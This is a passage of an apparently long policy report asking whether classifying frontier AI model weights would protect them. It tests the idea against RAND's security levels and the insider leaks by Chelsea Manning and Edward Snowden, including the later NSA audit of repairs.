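# Leaks by Cleared Insiders as Evidence on Whether Classification Would Secure AI Weights

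## Classified handling and the security levels proposed for AI weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, produced by training, that determine what it can do. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the limits its maker put on it, so some people propose that the United States classify the weights of its most capable models, as it does war plans and intelligence reports. Classified handling is the set of legal, physical, technical and personnel rules that apply once the government marks information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

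Much of the appeal of classifying AI weights is that the system already exists, with investigators, guarded rooms and separate networks. But Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden, Reality Winner and Jack Teixeira all held security clearances and passed classified material to people who had none.

Classification would probably make the weights safer than they would be on an ordinary office network, but anyone judging the proposal needs to know which attackers it would keep out. A control that stops a criminal gang on the internet may do nothing to stop an engineer with a valid login, and a control that stops the engineer may only delay an intelligence service with a year and ten million dollars to spend.

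### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

RAND, an American research institute, focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they are the product of everything expensive about a model, namely the computing power, data and algorithmic work. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who takes the weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, which is the model's structure before training, but may be able to work it out from the weights. A follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a stolen weight file as an immediate capability because the thief can run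 the model and retrain it for other purposes without doing any research.

A company that serves a model over the internet can watch what customers do with it, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a stolen copy on somebody else's machines. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for some time, and by then there may be many copies. RAND counted one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The sources it cites concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

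Under classification law, a leak does not automatically declassify information. This rule has some use for a diplomatic cable, since cleared people must go on protecting it. But a copy of AI weights on a server abroad works equally well whatever its legal status, so protection has to stop the copy from leaving.

### The working parts of classified handling

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets three classification levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a disclosure. Confidential covers damage to national security, Secret covers serious damage, and Top Secret covers exceptionally grave damage. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level when in significant doubt. The levels don't depend on who might try to steal the information, so a Top Secret marking shows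 how harmful a loss would be but not how capable a thief the safeguards can withstand. This is most of the difficulty in comparing classification with any scheme based on attackers.

The order also limits what the government can classify. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. Weights that a private company trained with its own money meet none of these conditions by default, however dangerous the model. The government would have to buy them, commission them or take control of them in some other way. The weights would also need to fit one of the order's subject categories, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" looks like the best fit. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, a rule that rival labs would presumably invoke.

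*Clearance and need to know.* Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information* (1995), sets three conditions for access: a favorable decision after a background investigation (commonly called a security clearance), a demonstrated need to know, and a signed nondisclosure agreement. Employees must consent to let investigators see their bank records, credit reports and foreign travel records while they have access and for three years afterwards. Agencies must clear no more people than their work requires. Foreign nationals with special expertise can get only limited access to particular projects, and only for compelling reasons, which would constrain any AI lab that recruits worldwide. Between full investigations, the government now runs automated checks of cleared people's records, a practice called continuous vetting.

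A clearance is a prediction that a person can be trusted with classified information. The need-to-know rule is supposed to limit the damage when that prediction is wrong. Under the 1995 order, anyone who holds classified information must determine that the person asking needs that specific information for an official task, and must challenge requests that seem poorly founded. This works well enough when one official asks another for a folder, but on a shared network the decision can be made just once, when someone grants an account.

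The 2009 order restricts access to classified information, but it also directs agency heads to make that information "accessible to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions for access, and to favor common formats that increase its availability. This makes sense for intelligence, which is of little use if nobody can find it. Nobody has a comparable reason to spread copies of a weight file, so a classified system for weights could drop these sharing requirements, though it would have to do so deliberately.

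Some classified information is further restricted within its level, so a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to it. The two main forms of restriction are Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which covers intelligence material, and special access programs. Directive 704 of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2008) governs eligibility for SCI, and Executive Order 13526 governs special access programs. Unless the President authorizes otherwise, only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create a special access program. Where no statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access are not sufficient to protect it. The number of people with access must be reasonably small. Special access programs are probably the order's most relevant tool for AI weights,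 because they are meant for information that ordinary clearances do not adequately protect.

*SCIFs.* A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room or building constructed and accredited for work on SCI. Intelligence Community Directive 705, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), allows people to process, store, use and discuss SCI only in a SCIF. An agency head can waive the uniform construction standards for a documented mission need. The directive also let agencies keep running older SCIFs under the standards of their latest accreditation, so for more than fourteen years two accredited SCIFs could differ a good deal. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence said that all SCIFs in the United States must meet the directive's requirements, according to the Security Industry Association (2026), a trade body.

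Walls, locks and shielding work against outsiders but do much less to stop people with authorized access from carrying material out in a bag. Executive Order 13526 forbids anyone to remove classified information from official premises without authorization, but the rule's effectiveness depends on how thorough exit searches are.

*Separate networks and system accreditation.* Classified data travels on networks separate from the public internet. The two main shared ones are SIPRNet, for Secret information, and JWICS, for Top Secret and sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Each system also needs official approval, called accreditation or authorization, before it goes into use. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), issued by the Committee on National Security Systems and usually cited as CNSSI 1253, sets the rules for choosing a system's safeguards.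 The owner rates the system low, moderate or high separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, then takes the matching baseline of controls and adjusts it. A system that stores AI weights might rate high for confidentiality and low for availability if its owner could tolerate it being offline for a day.

The baselines assume that these organizations contain insider threats, and that advanced attackers are targeting the systems and may already be in them. But CNSS intended the baselines to address those threats only minimally. The baselines also leave out the extra requirements for classified data and for connections between networks at different levels, which system owners have to add through supplements called overlays.

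The owner of a classified system may not remove a control from the requirements merely because it is too expensive. The owner may, however, leave the control uninstalled if the security plan records the gap and its justification and a further plan tracks it. A classified system can therefore operate with official approval while a control is missing and listed in the paperwork as a task for later, which is important to know when reading accident reports.

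*Insider threat programs and contractors.* An insider threat program monitors, reports and investigates risks from people with authorized access. These programs date back to Executive Order 13587 of 2011, on the security of classified networks. In 2018, the Information Security Oversight Office, which is part of the National Archives and supervises classification, revised the directive for industry to include the executive branch's insider threat policy and minimum standards.

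As a private company, an AI lab would almost certainly come under the federal rules for contractors that handle classified information, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), codified at 32 CFR part 117. The rules cover classified information that a contractor develops itself as well as information the government discloses to it, so they could reach weights trained under a government contract. They provide for "closed areas" to hold classified material too large or awkward for an approved safe, a description that fits a server hall fairly well. Their definition of access suits weights less well. It refers to the ability and opportunity "to gain knowledge of classified information," but a person would learn little from looking at billions of numbers. Security for weights has to prevent copying, which a person can do without understanding the file.

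All of these parts involve penalties. Executive Order 13526 lists sanctions ranging from a reprimand to removal and loss of access, and cleared people also learn about criminal penalties in training. The threat of prison may deter an employee who lives in the United States, but it does little to deter a foreign officer working from another continent.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

The vocabulary for describing attackers on AI weights comes from RAND. By 2024 several AI companies had published safety policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models, but RAND found that the policies lacked concrete security plans. Such policies have spread since. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

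RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions but call the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel set for research ideas.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Head start | Level meant to stop it |
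|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far less expertise and money | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for the insider, significant access to sensitive resources | SL3 |
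| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

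RAND wrote that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but it described an SL5 system more tentatively, as one "that could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND also estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

The classes and levels are based on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts (31 in the study's conclusion). Fourteen of the 32 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from national security agencies, six from the information security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs. Only two specialized in insider threats, which is a small number for assessing the risk of insider leaks.

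After drafting the five attacker classes, the researchers listed 38 ways someone might steal weights. They included a method if its real-world use was documented, if several experts said that secret cases existed, or if most of those who commented thought it was new but likely. Most of the methods are technical, but five work through people: bribery and other cooperation, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, pressure on the organization, and access that the organization itself approves.

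The experts then scored each route's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic defenses. Each score was for a single operation, and RAND pointed out that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. Because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, the final scores were not strict averages, and RAND described them as a conceptual "center of mass."

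Those scores mostly determined the level to which each defense was assigned. A defense against a given route went into the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on that route. For example, if a kind of eavesdropping scored 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, defenses against it would first appear at SL4. Further rounds of consultation adjusted the lists, partly to allow for measures that back each other up.

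All of this is organized expert judgment, and RAND acknowledged its weak points. The experts agreed much more about attackers up to OC3 than about states. They generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but their views on attacks that work through people varied widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

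### What a lone leaker tests

RAND excluded insiders from the threat model for SL2, while noting that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A lab can therefore fully meet SL2 and still have very little to stop a disgruntled employee. SL3 is the first level intended to protect against one.

RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. A system must withstand both to count as SL3. The insiders in OC3 range from office workers with a login to privileged users, such as system administrators, who have more technical rights than ordinary users and are much harder to stop.

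SL4 and SL5 address attacks by states, which still use insiders. Each of RAND's attacker classes includes the capacities of those below it. An intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee who would never have acted alone, or have its own candidate apply for a job, and RAND's OC4 team includes specialists in this kind of work. The resulting insider has the same access as a lone leaker, along with money, training, patience and a prepared way to get the weights out.

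Leaks by people acting alone are therefore stronger evidence against a classified system's security than for it. If the system would have let such a person leave with the weights, it falls short of SL3, and also of SL4 and SL5, since a state could recruit that same person. If it would have stopped every one of them, it has passed a test at SL3, but this is very little evidence about whether it meets SL5.

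A single leak does not settle the question either, because "likely" allows for some failures. A system that stops nearly every insider will still fail occasionally when very many people have access. The relevant evidence is how often failures happen and whether a weights project would rely on the same kinds of controls that failed.

### The definition of a level and its benchmark

Each of RAND's security levels has a definition and a benchmark, which people often confuse. The definition states which attackers the system can stop. The benchmark lists the measures that RAND and its experts estimated to be the minimum needed to stop them. Installing everything on the SL3 list is evidence, but not proof, that a lab has reached SL3. RAND wrote that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

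Classifying AI weights would not by itself achieve SL5. The SL5 benchmark does call for protection equivalent to that required for Top Secret/SCI, but this is one item on a list that also includes a completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers of security, and every measure from the four levels below. RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, although the US government had been running Top Secret facilities for decades. RAND also named several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that had invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

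Classification sorts secrets by the harm their loss would do and then prescribes safeguards, while RAND sorts safeguards by the attackers they stop, so the levels in one scheme don't translate directly into levels in the other. Comparing the two lists of measures is useful, but it only shows what the measures are meant to do. The leaks show how classification's safeguards performed when a cleared person decided to break the rules.

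### Four questions to ask of each leak

An assessor can get from a leak to a judgment about weights by asking the same four questions each time.

1. Which control should have stopped it? There is usually more than one candidate. If a cleared person copied files that had no bearing on the job, need to know should have kept them out of reach, and monitoring should have picked up the copying. Naming the control keeps the discussion away from the person's motives, which tend to fill the news coverage and are of little help in designing a vault.

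2. Was that control absent, present only on paper, or defeated? An absent control is the most hopeful finding, because a weights project could install it. A control that existed only on paper is a warning about institutions: the rule was there, and a new rule with the same wording may go the same way. A control that worked as designed and still lost to the insider is the strongest evidence against relying on it.

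3. What class of attacker was this? Somebody acting alone with ordinary access belongs in OC3. So does a privileged user acting alone, though at the hard end of the class. Someone working for a foreign service belongs in OC4 or OC5, depending on the effort behind the operation. An intrusion from outside, with no insider involved, tests a different set of controls.

4. Would the same act have yielded a set of weights? Carrying out a few printed pages shows that nobody searched the bag, but no one carries out terabytes that way. Copying a large archive to portable storage comes much closer. The answer depends on the size of the haul, the route it took, and whether the person's access would have extended to the complete file or only to a program that runs the model.

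## Manning and Snowden: bulk copying from classified networks

Chelsea Manning in 2010 and Edward Snowden in 2013 copied whole archives from networks that only cleared people could use. These cases are better evidence about model weights than most leaks are, because stealing weights would similarly involve one person moving a great deal of data off a protected system. The government spent the three years between the two leaks repairing the weaknesses that Manning had exposed. Snowden still took a larger amount of data from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own classified networks.

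### Manning's access and what she took

Manning joined the Army in 2007 and trained as an all-source intelligence analyst, someone who combines reports of many kinds into an assessment for commanders. The clearest official account of the case is the 2018 opinion of the Army Court of Criminal Appeals, which FindLaw reproduces as *United States v. Manning*. She held a clearance and then a higher one that gave her access to compartmented material, and in 2008 she signed two nondisclosure agreements. Better training would not have done much to prevent her leaks, because she already had extensive training in information security. In June 2008 she made a slide show on operations security that ended by warning against posting classified information on the internet.

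In October 2009 Manning deployed to Forward Operating Base Hammer in Iraq with a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division. Her job involved heavy downloading because she had to retrieve reports of "significant activities," the military's records of incidents in the war, and plot them on maps.

SIPRNet, the shared Secret network, gave Manning access to far more than her job required. The Los Angeles Times' *Army private charged in earlier leak had access to latest WikiLeak papers* (2010) reported that her access extended well beyond material about Iraq. She could search a State Department database of diplomatic cables about countries with no part in the war. According to Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*, the State Department's documents were on SIPRNet because the Defense Department had asked for them several years earlier as a resource for the military.

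Manning first copied records from the Iraq and Afghanistan war databases onto a compact disc inside the SCIF and carried the disc to her quarters. In January 2010, on leave in Maryland, she uploaded the records to WikiLeaks, a website that published secret documents. The charge against her cited more than 380,000 records from the Iraq database. The Washington Times (2017) reported that a later government damage review counted over 400,000 records on Iraq and over 90,000 documents on Afghanistan. In March she copied about 700 assessments of detainees at Guantanamo. Late that month she put an unauthorized bulk-download program called Wget on her SIPRNet workstation and used it to copy about 250,000 State Department cables.

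The larger file of cables was corrupted, so Manning could not upload everything, and she pleaded guilty to sending more than seventy-five of them. A better measure of the controls is the 250,000 cables that one ordinary account could copy from the database without anyone intervening.

By then WikiLeaks had published a cable she had sent it about a dispute involving Iceland. On March 15 it posted another document from her, an Army counterintelligence report on WikiLeaks itself. Both were online before she copied the bulk of the cables. Law enforcement heard about her on May 25, when Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had confided in online, reported her. The Army detained her about five days later. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017.

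### Discs, logs and warnings

During pretrial testimony, a prosecutor asked Captain Thomas Cherepko, who was responsible for information security on the brigade's networks, what prevented a soldier from burning classified information onto a disc. Cherepko answered that nothing in the system blocked it and that the brigade simply trusted its soldiers, according to an unofficial transcript that the journalist Alexa O'Brien published in *Witness*.

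Some officers in the brigade had to burn discs to share information with Iraqi forces. A few machines with a log of every disc might have met that need. But soldiers also bought music, films and games at the local market and loaded them onto their classified computers. Cherepko deleted what he found on the shared drive, but it kept reappearing. He told his superiors, and nobody was punished. A defense summary of his expected testimony mentioned one soldier whose computer held 500 gigabytes of unauthorized material. That is as large as the weights of some sizable AI models, though this material had been moved onto a Secret network, and a thief would have to move weights off one.

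The network had never been accredited. According to the same defense summary, Cherepko did not know that he had to prepare the application, and the brigade never had even an interim approval to operate. It also never received the formal inspection that the rules in Iraq required. He could give investigators only some of the logs they wanted, because the brigade kept generic server logs for troubleshooting but did not keep others. He could not find Manning's signed acceptable-use policy, or his own.

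The problems went beyond one brigade. After the leak, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered two internal reviews. They found an "over-reliance" on removable storage in units deployed abroad and limited means of monitoring what users did on classified networks, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told senators that monitoring had focused on outside intruders, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. The Pentagon had begun installing security software on its computers in the United States in 2008. But Ferguson said it was harder to install in Iraq, where many systems were "cobbled together," Computerwoche reported.

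Manning's superiors also had warnings about her. The Secretary of the Army ordered an investigation under Lieutenant General Robert Caslen. Its findings are known mainly from testimony and officials' remarks to the press, which O'Brien (2012) collected in *Investigations*. Manning's direct supervisor had reported that she threw chairs and shouted at higher-ranking soldiers. Both the supervisor and a mental health specialist advised against sending her to Iraq. Commanders sent her anyway because they were short of analysts, and then each assumed that someone else was dealing with the problem. In December 2009, she tipped a table of computers onto the floor while being reprimanded for lateness, according to trial testimony reported in The Washington Times (2013).

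CBS News quoted an official as saying that Manning's immediate supervisors had not followed the procedures for overseeing the secure area, which greatly increased the risk of a breach. The Army eventually took action against 15 people.

Many soldiers lose their tempers and never leak anything, so these warnings were weak evidence that Manning would leak. The investigators reportedly did not fault the decision to give her a clearance. The more useful finding is that the warnings had no effect on her access. A supervisor's concern could have led to a temporary suspension of her SIPRNet account, which would have been a small step and easy to reverse, but she kept working as an analyst while her superiors left the matter to one another.

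Several controls should have stopped Manning. Need to know should have kept a brigade analyst in Iraq from reading about a dispute over Iceland. A block on writing discs should have prevented the copying, and monitoring should have detected a quarter of a million cables going to one workstation. Both were missing, which accreditation should have revealed. Need to know, accreditation and the ban on unauthorized software were formal requirements, but they did not stop her. Manning asked Julian Assange, the leader of WikiLeaks, for help in moving around SIPRNet anonymously, though there were few working controls to evade.

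Manning belongs in RAND's OC3 class because she was an insider with ordinary access and had no outside backing until she approached WikiLeaks. Copying a terabyte of weights the way she copied the files would have taken more than 1,400 CDs, since each holds about 700 megabytes. The discs' limited capacity would have slowed her down more than any security control on the network did.

### What the government had installed by mid-2013

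The quickest fix was to restrict removable media. By March 2011 the Pentagon had disabled writing to such media on most SIPRNet terminals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). Serbu, a reporter at Federal News Network, put the share at 88 percent. Officials said that new software on the remaining machines would report every write, and every unauthorized attempt, in real time. State also moved its cables from SIPRNet to JWICS, the Top Secret network, according to the blog emptywheel's *One Year After Collateral Murder Release, DOD’s Networks Are Still Glaring Security Problem*, which noted that the Pentagon was still at least a year from being able to track who was opening what across its own systems.

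Monitoring came more slowly. In written answers published by FAS (2012), Pentagon officials said that US Cyber Command was now monitoring SIPRNet and could report "certain anomalous behaviors." They had also set up their first formal program to check whether units complied with the access rules. The officials added that knowing about the monitoring would itself deter people. It may deter someone who wants to keep a job, but it is less likely to deter someone who expects to be caught or to leave the country.

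The main structural reform was Executive Order 13587, which Obama signed in October 2011. It made agency heads responsible for the security of classified information on their networks and required each agency to run an insider threat program under a senior official. It also set up what is now called the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to develop a policy for the whole government. The Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA became jointly responsible for technical safeguards on classified networks. In November 2012 the White House issued the national policy and its minimum standards, which required agencies to monitor users' activity on classified networks, combine personnel, security and counterintelligence information about those users, and train employees to recognize an insider threat.

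Insider threat standards took time to carry out. *Army Establishes Insider Threat Program* (Aftergood, 2013) reported that the Army formally created its program on July 31, 2013, the day after a military judge convicted Manning. The directive required the Army to develop the means to monitor users on SIPRNet and JWICS, so three years after the leak, Manning's own service was still ordering the monitoring that might have caught her. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the Defense Department had a mixed record of carrying out the reforms, as Homeland Security Today reported.

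By the summer of 2013, the government had blocked the method Manning used to take files out on most Secret-level computers and had some monitoring on SIPRNet. Many of the other planned safeguards were not yet in place. By then, Snowden had been copying files from different networks for almost a year.

### Snowden's clearance and his job

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) is the fullest official account of Snowden. He joined the CIA in 2006 as an entry-level communications technician. In 2009 he moved to Perot Systems, a contractor that Dell bought the same year, and became a system administrator at NSA sites.

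Snowden's clearance moved with him between jobs. On March 31, 2009, NSA security staff checked his record in the clearance database that the intelligence agencies share, found nothing against him, and approved his access a week later. An entry whose nature remains classified was later added to his record. The NSA did not learn of it at the time, and the Committee noted that the database's alerting function has since been fixed. In September 2010 Dell tried to move him to a job supporting CIA systems, and the CIA refused him access because of what the database showed, but less than two years later he was administering NSA servers in Hawaii.

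The contractor that carried out Snowden's routine reinvestigation in 2011 found nothing derogatory. A government review after the leaks called that work incomplete because the investigators had not confirmed his CIA employment, spoken to his supervisors there, or checked his own account of a past security violation. Their only character references were the two he had supplied, his mother and his girlfriend. Before moving to Hawaii, he also passed a polygraph examination on his second attempt, after the first was inconclusive.

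In Hawaii, Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between the NSA's internal servers. According to the Committee, he began mass downloads on July 12, 2012, a few weeks after a quarrel with NSA managers over a faulty software update. He used bulk-download tools that the NSA provided for administrators, including Wget, which Manning had smuggled onto her machine. He then used his administrator's rights to search colleagues' personal drives, and asked several colleagues for their security credentials to reach material he could not otherwise access. None of these methods required advanced computer skills. One of the colleagues he asked later lost a clearance and resigned.

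In 2012 another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was unusually full and asked what he was doing. Snowden named a task that fitted his duties. The NSA's automated alerts for abnormal network traffic did not go off, because he normally moved large quantities of data for his work. The NSA logged users' actions on its standard workstations, but during a change of equipment many desks in Hawaii had a hybrid setup that left a loophole. The Committee found no evidence that the agency knew about the loophole.

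In March 2013 Snowden took a new job in Hawaii as an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. The job gave him access to more documents, but his new desk lacked the hybrid setup, so he drove twenty minutes to his old building after hours and removed documents from there. His new duties gave him no reason to visit it. Ending his access to the old desk on the day he changed jobs would have been an ordinary administrative step and would have cut off this route.

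Snowden flew to Hong Kong on May 19 after telling his supervisor he needed medical leave. Booz Allen began looking for him on June 3, when he failed to return, and reported him to the NSA on June 5, the day the first article based on his documents appeared.

The Committee estimated that Snowden took about 1.5 million documents from JWICS and the NSA's internal NSANet. By August 2016, the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 percent of them.

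### What Snowden and his critics dispute

The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) recounted that Snowden and other critics denied the report's conclusions and that his supporters called it biased. Much of the dispute is about his motives and honesty. The Committee called him a serial fabricator and traced his actions to workplace grievances. Snowden has described them as a protest against illegitimate surveillance and named the intelligence director's testimony to Congress in March 2013 as his breaking point. The Committee replied that the mass downloads began eight months before that testimony. Snowden also says he raised concerns with more than ten officials, but the Committee found no evidence of this.

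Two of the disputes matter more for security. Snowden does not accept the 1.5 million figure because, he says, investigators failed to separate the files he copied from those he had only touched. Even the House Intelligence Committee's press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), called the number an estimate. Snowden has also denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords.

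The Committee's methods do not settle these points. To avoid disturbing a future prosecution, its staff did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department had identified as a possible trial witness. Instead of interviewing his co-workers and supervisors, they spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with them. It is reasonable to treat the passages on his character with caution. The technical account rests largely on the NSA's own reconstruction of what he did, and the agency had little reason to invent its own failures. The exact number of documents also matters less than the argument over it suggests, because the same controls failed even if he took only a tenth as many.

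The public evidence suggests that Snowden was a privileged user acting alone, which would place him among the OC3 attackers who are harder to defend against. Most of the Committee's section on foreign influence is redacted, so an outsider cannot rule out foreign involvement. He spent about ten months removing files in bulk and had administrator's rights for most of that time. If a complete weight file had been stored on a server he administered, he could very probably have taken it.

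### The 2016 audit of the NSA's repairs

In the summer of 2013 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, announced that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators and sharply reduce their number. These measures became part of Secure the Net, a program of 40 initiatives that the NSA was supposed to finish by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress that 34 were complete.

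Congress asked for an independent check, and the Department of Defense Inspector General produced *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report stayed secret until the government released a redacted version in response to a freedom of information request (Government Executive, 2017). The auditors picked seven initiatives they considered especially important for limiting and monitoring privileged users, then visited four sites: NSA headquarters, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University.

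| Initiative | NSA's date for completion, where the audit gives one | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new model for system administration, with tiers of access | December 2014 | Carried out |
| Count the system administrators | August 2013 | Carried out |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | | Partly carried out; server racks unlocked at three of the four sites |
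| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | | Partly carried out; some high-risk users not covered |
| Monitor what privileged users do | | Not carried out effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | July 2013 | Not carried out effectively; numbers rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | March 2014 | Not carried out effectively; numbers rose |

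The Department of Defense Inspector General reported that the NSA failed to reduce its number of privileged users after the leaks. The agency did not know how many it had beforehand. It had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which it no longer had by the time of the audit. After the leaks, it withdrew privileged access from a group of users and made them reapply. It then compared the number who returned with a starting figure it could not support, and reported a reduction. The number of privileged users rose steadily afterwards.

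The NSA handled data transfer agents, the people authorized to carry data on removable media, in much the same way. Its hand-kept list of them had become corrupted in the months before the breach. In early 2014 the agency asked everyone who wanted this authority to apply for it. It compared the number of requests with an unsupported estimate, declared a reduction and closed the initiative. Over the following year it approved more and more agents.

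The auditors blamed the NSA's lack of a strategy. The agency had not decided beforehand what would count as finishing an initiative, and in some cases wrote its internal report on one only after declaring it complete. Its deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing particular risks. The NSA asked them to reword that sentence to reflect the urgency of the moment. They agreed that the situation had been urgent but left the sentence unchanged.

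In its reply, the NSA called its progress a good news story. It said it had made extensive improvements in a short time while running a vast network whose demands changed daily. It also said that no single measure can remove insider risk, but that its layers of defense had reduced that risk significantly. The auditors accepted that the risk could not be eliminated, but they judged three of the layers ineffective, including monitoring of privileged users, the one most relevant to preventing another Snowden.

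The audit that found partial success for the two-person rule tested whether two people had to be present to enter a server room, and Snowden did not need to enter one. The House Committee thought that two-person control over moving data to removable media would have helped to stop him, but this measure was not among the seven initiatives that the auditors examined. The Committee also reported that many Secure the Net measures remained unfinished in July 2014, and that four were still outstanding in August 2016.

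### Defeated controls and unfinished ones

Using these cases to judge a plan for securing AI weights requires distinguishing controls that an insider defeated from controls that officials had ordered but that were not yet working when the leak happened. A leak that happens before a control is working is not evidence that the control is weak, but it does show how slowly the institution installs controls.

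Snowden defeated a few controls that were in use. The traffic alerts failed because his theft resembled his work. AI labs would have the same trouble with alerts based on volume, because some of their engineers move large model files every day. Snowden also passed the polygraph. His reinvestigation is a less clear case, because it was done so carelessly that it is little evidence of what a thorough one would have found.

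Most of the other gaps were controls that did not exist yet. The House Intelligence Committee listed three fairly simple measures: automatically detecting misuse of bulk-download tools, physically disabling removable media for staff who did not need it, and requiring two people to control transfers. It concluded that these would have greatly reduced the number of files Snowden could remove, or stopped him altogether.

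That seems plausible, though nobody has tested it. The Committee reasoned from a method it already knew, and an administrator who found that method blocked might well have looked for another. Two-person control also depends on the second person being willing to refuse. By the Committee's account, several of Snowden's colleagues gave him their credentials when he asked. Some of them might have approved a transfer just as readily, particularly if he had described it as routine maintenance. A second person is a much better safeguard if they understand the transfer and have the authority to refuse it.

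After both leaks, the fixes were still incomplete three years later. Manning was arrested in May 2010, and 38 months later the Army was still ordering the means to monitor its networks. Snowden's leaks began in June 2013, and 38 months later auditors found that three of the seven NSA initiatives they examined were ineffective. The agencies had money, political pressure and a recent disaster to motivate them. An AI project that adopted classified handling would get the rules at once, but it might wait years for all the controls to work. Three years is a long time for an AI model, and its weights would be worth stealing throughout.

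An official statement that a control is complete should therefore count for little by itself. The NSA had marked both failed reductions as complete more than two years before the audit. An assessor would do better to ask when the control began working, which people and machines it covers, and who outside the organization has tried to get around it. For a promised reduction, the assessor should also ask for a reliable count from before it began, which the NSA could not provide.

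### The argument that these were the wrong networks

The government's best defense is that neither network was meant to lock information away. In *Joint Statement for the Record*, two Pentagon officials, Takai and Ferguson (2011), weighed the security of classified networks against the effort to share information after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The fear then was that one agency might hold a clue that another needed. The government deliberately gave military analysts access to State Department cables because of that fear, and some of the exposure to someone like Manning came with that decision. Even after her leak, senators at the 2011 hearing worried that agencies would go back to "information hoarding," according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

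On this view, the Manning and Snowden cases show that bulk copying can happen on networks built for thousands of users, but a weights project would be very different. It could keep the weights in a special access program limited to a few named people, on a machine connected to no shared network, with no requirement to help other agencies find them.

This argument is strong for Manning. Almost everything she took was available to her because of a deliberate policy of sharing it widely. Without that policy, a brigade analyst would have had no access to the cables. The brigade's security was also exceptionally poor, with an unaccredited network in a war zone. A purpose-built facility in the United States is very unlikely to be run that badly.

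The argument is weaker for Snowden. NSANet was the internal network of a single agency that specializes in secret work, and he worked at a permanent NSA site. JWICS was a shared network, but State had chosen it after Manning as a more secure place for its cables. By the Committee's account, Snowden also used his administrator's rights to get more than the network offered to everyone. A small, isolated system for weights would still need administrators to install updates, replace failed drives and move files, though there could be far fewer of them than at the NSA, and they could be watched much more closely.

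Neither case shows how well a small, tightly restricted program would have stopped the same people. Snowden took his documents from NSANet and JWICS. The absence of a comparable public leak from a special access program could mean that such programs work well, that few people have tried, or that the failures are still secret. The later thefts of hacking tools from the NSA and CIA are better evidence on this question, because the tools were large digital files that relatively few people needed to use.

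## Winner and Teixeira: printed documents carried out of Top Secret facilities

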